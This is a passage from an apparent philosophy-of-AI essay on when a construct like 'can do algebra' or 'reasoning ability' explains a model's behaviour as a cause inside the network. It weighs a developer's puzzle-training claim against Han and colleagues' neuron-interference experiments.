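A predictive construct can even provide a modest explanation. If we say that a glass broke because it was fragile, we imply that most glasses like it would have broken too and that the blow wasn't unusually hard, without saying anything about the glass's molecular structure. Likewise, if we say that a model solved an equation because it can do algebra, we imply that it would have solved similar equations and that its answer wasn't guessed or memorized.

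Claims about causes inside the network need more support. A developer might say that training on puzzles strengthened a model's reasoning ability, which improved its answers to legal questions. This is true only if the training changed something in the network that also affects the legal answers. Better scores on both puzzles and legal questions don't establish this, because the training data may have taught the model two separate things.

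The sceptic's premise is more convincing if it applies only to claims that a construct names a cause inside a network, and if it doesn't require a single dominant part. The revised premise could be that such a claim is true only if some part, or organized group of parts, affects most of the behaviour attributed to the construct.

Han and colleagues' experiments partly test this requirement. Interfering with the neurons important to one formal reasoning task also harmed performance on the others, which is some evidence of a shared cause. But the experiments don't show whether strengthening those neurons would improve performance on all the tasks, and the developer's claim about puzzles and legal questions would require that kind of improvement.
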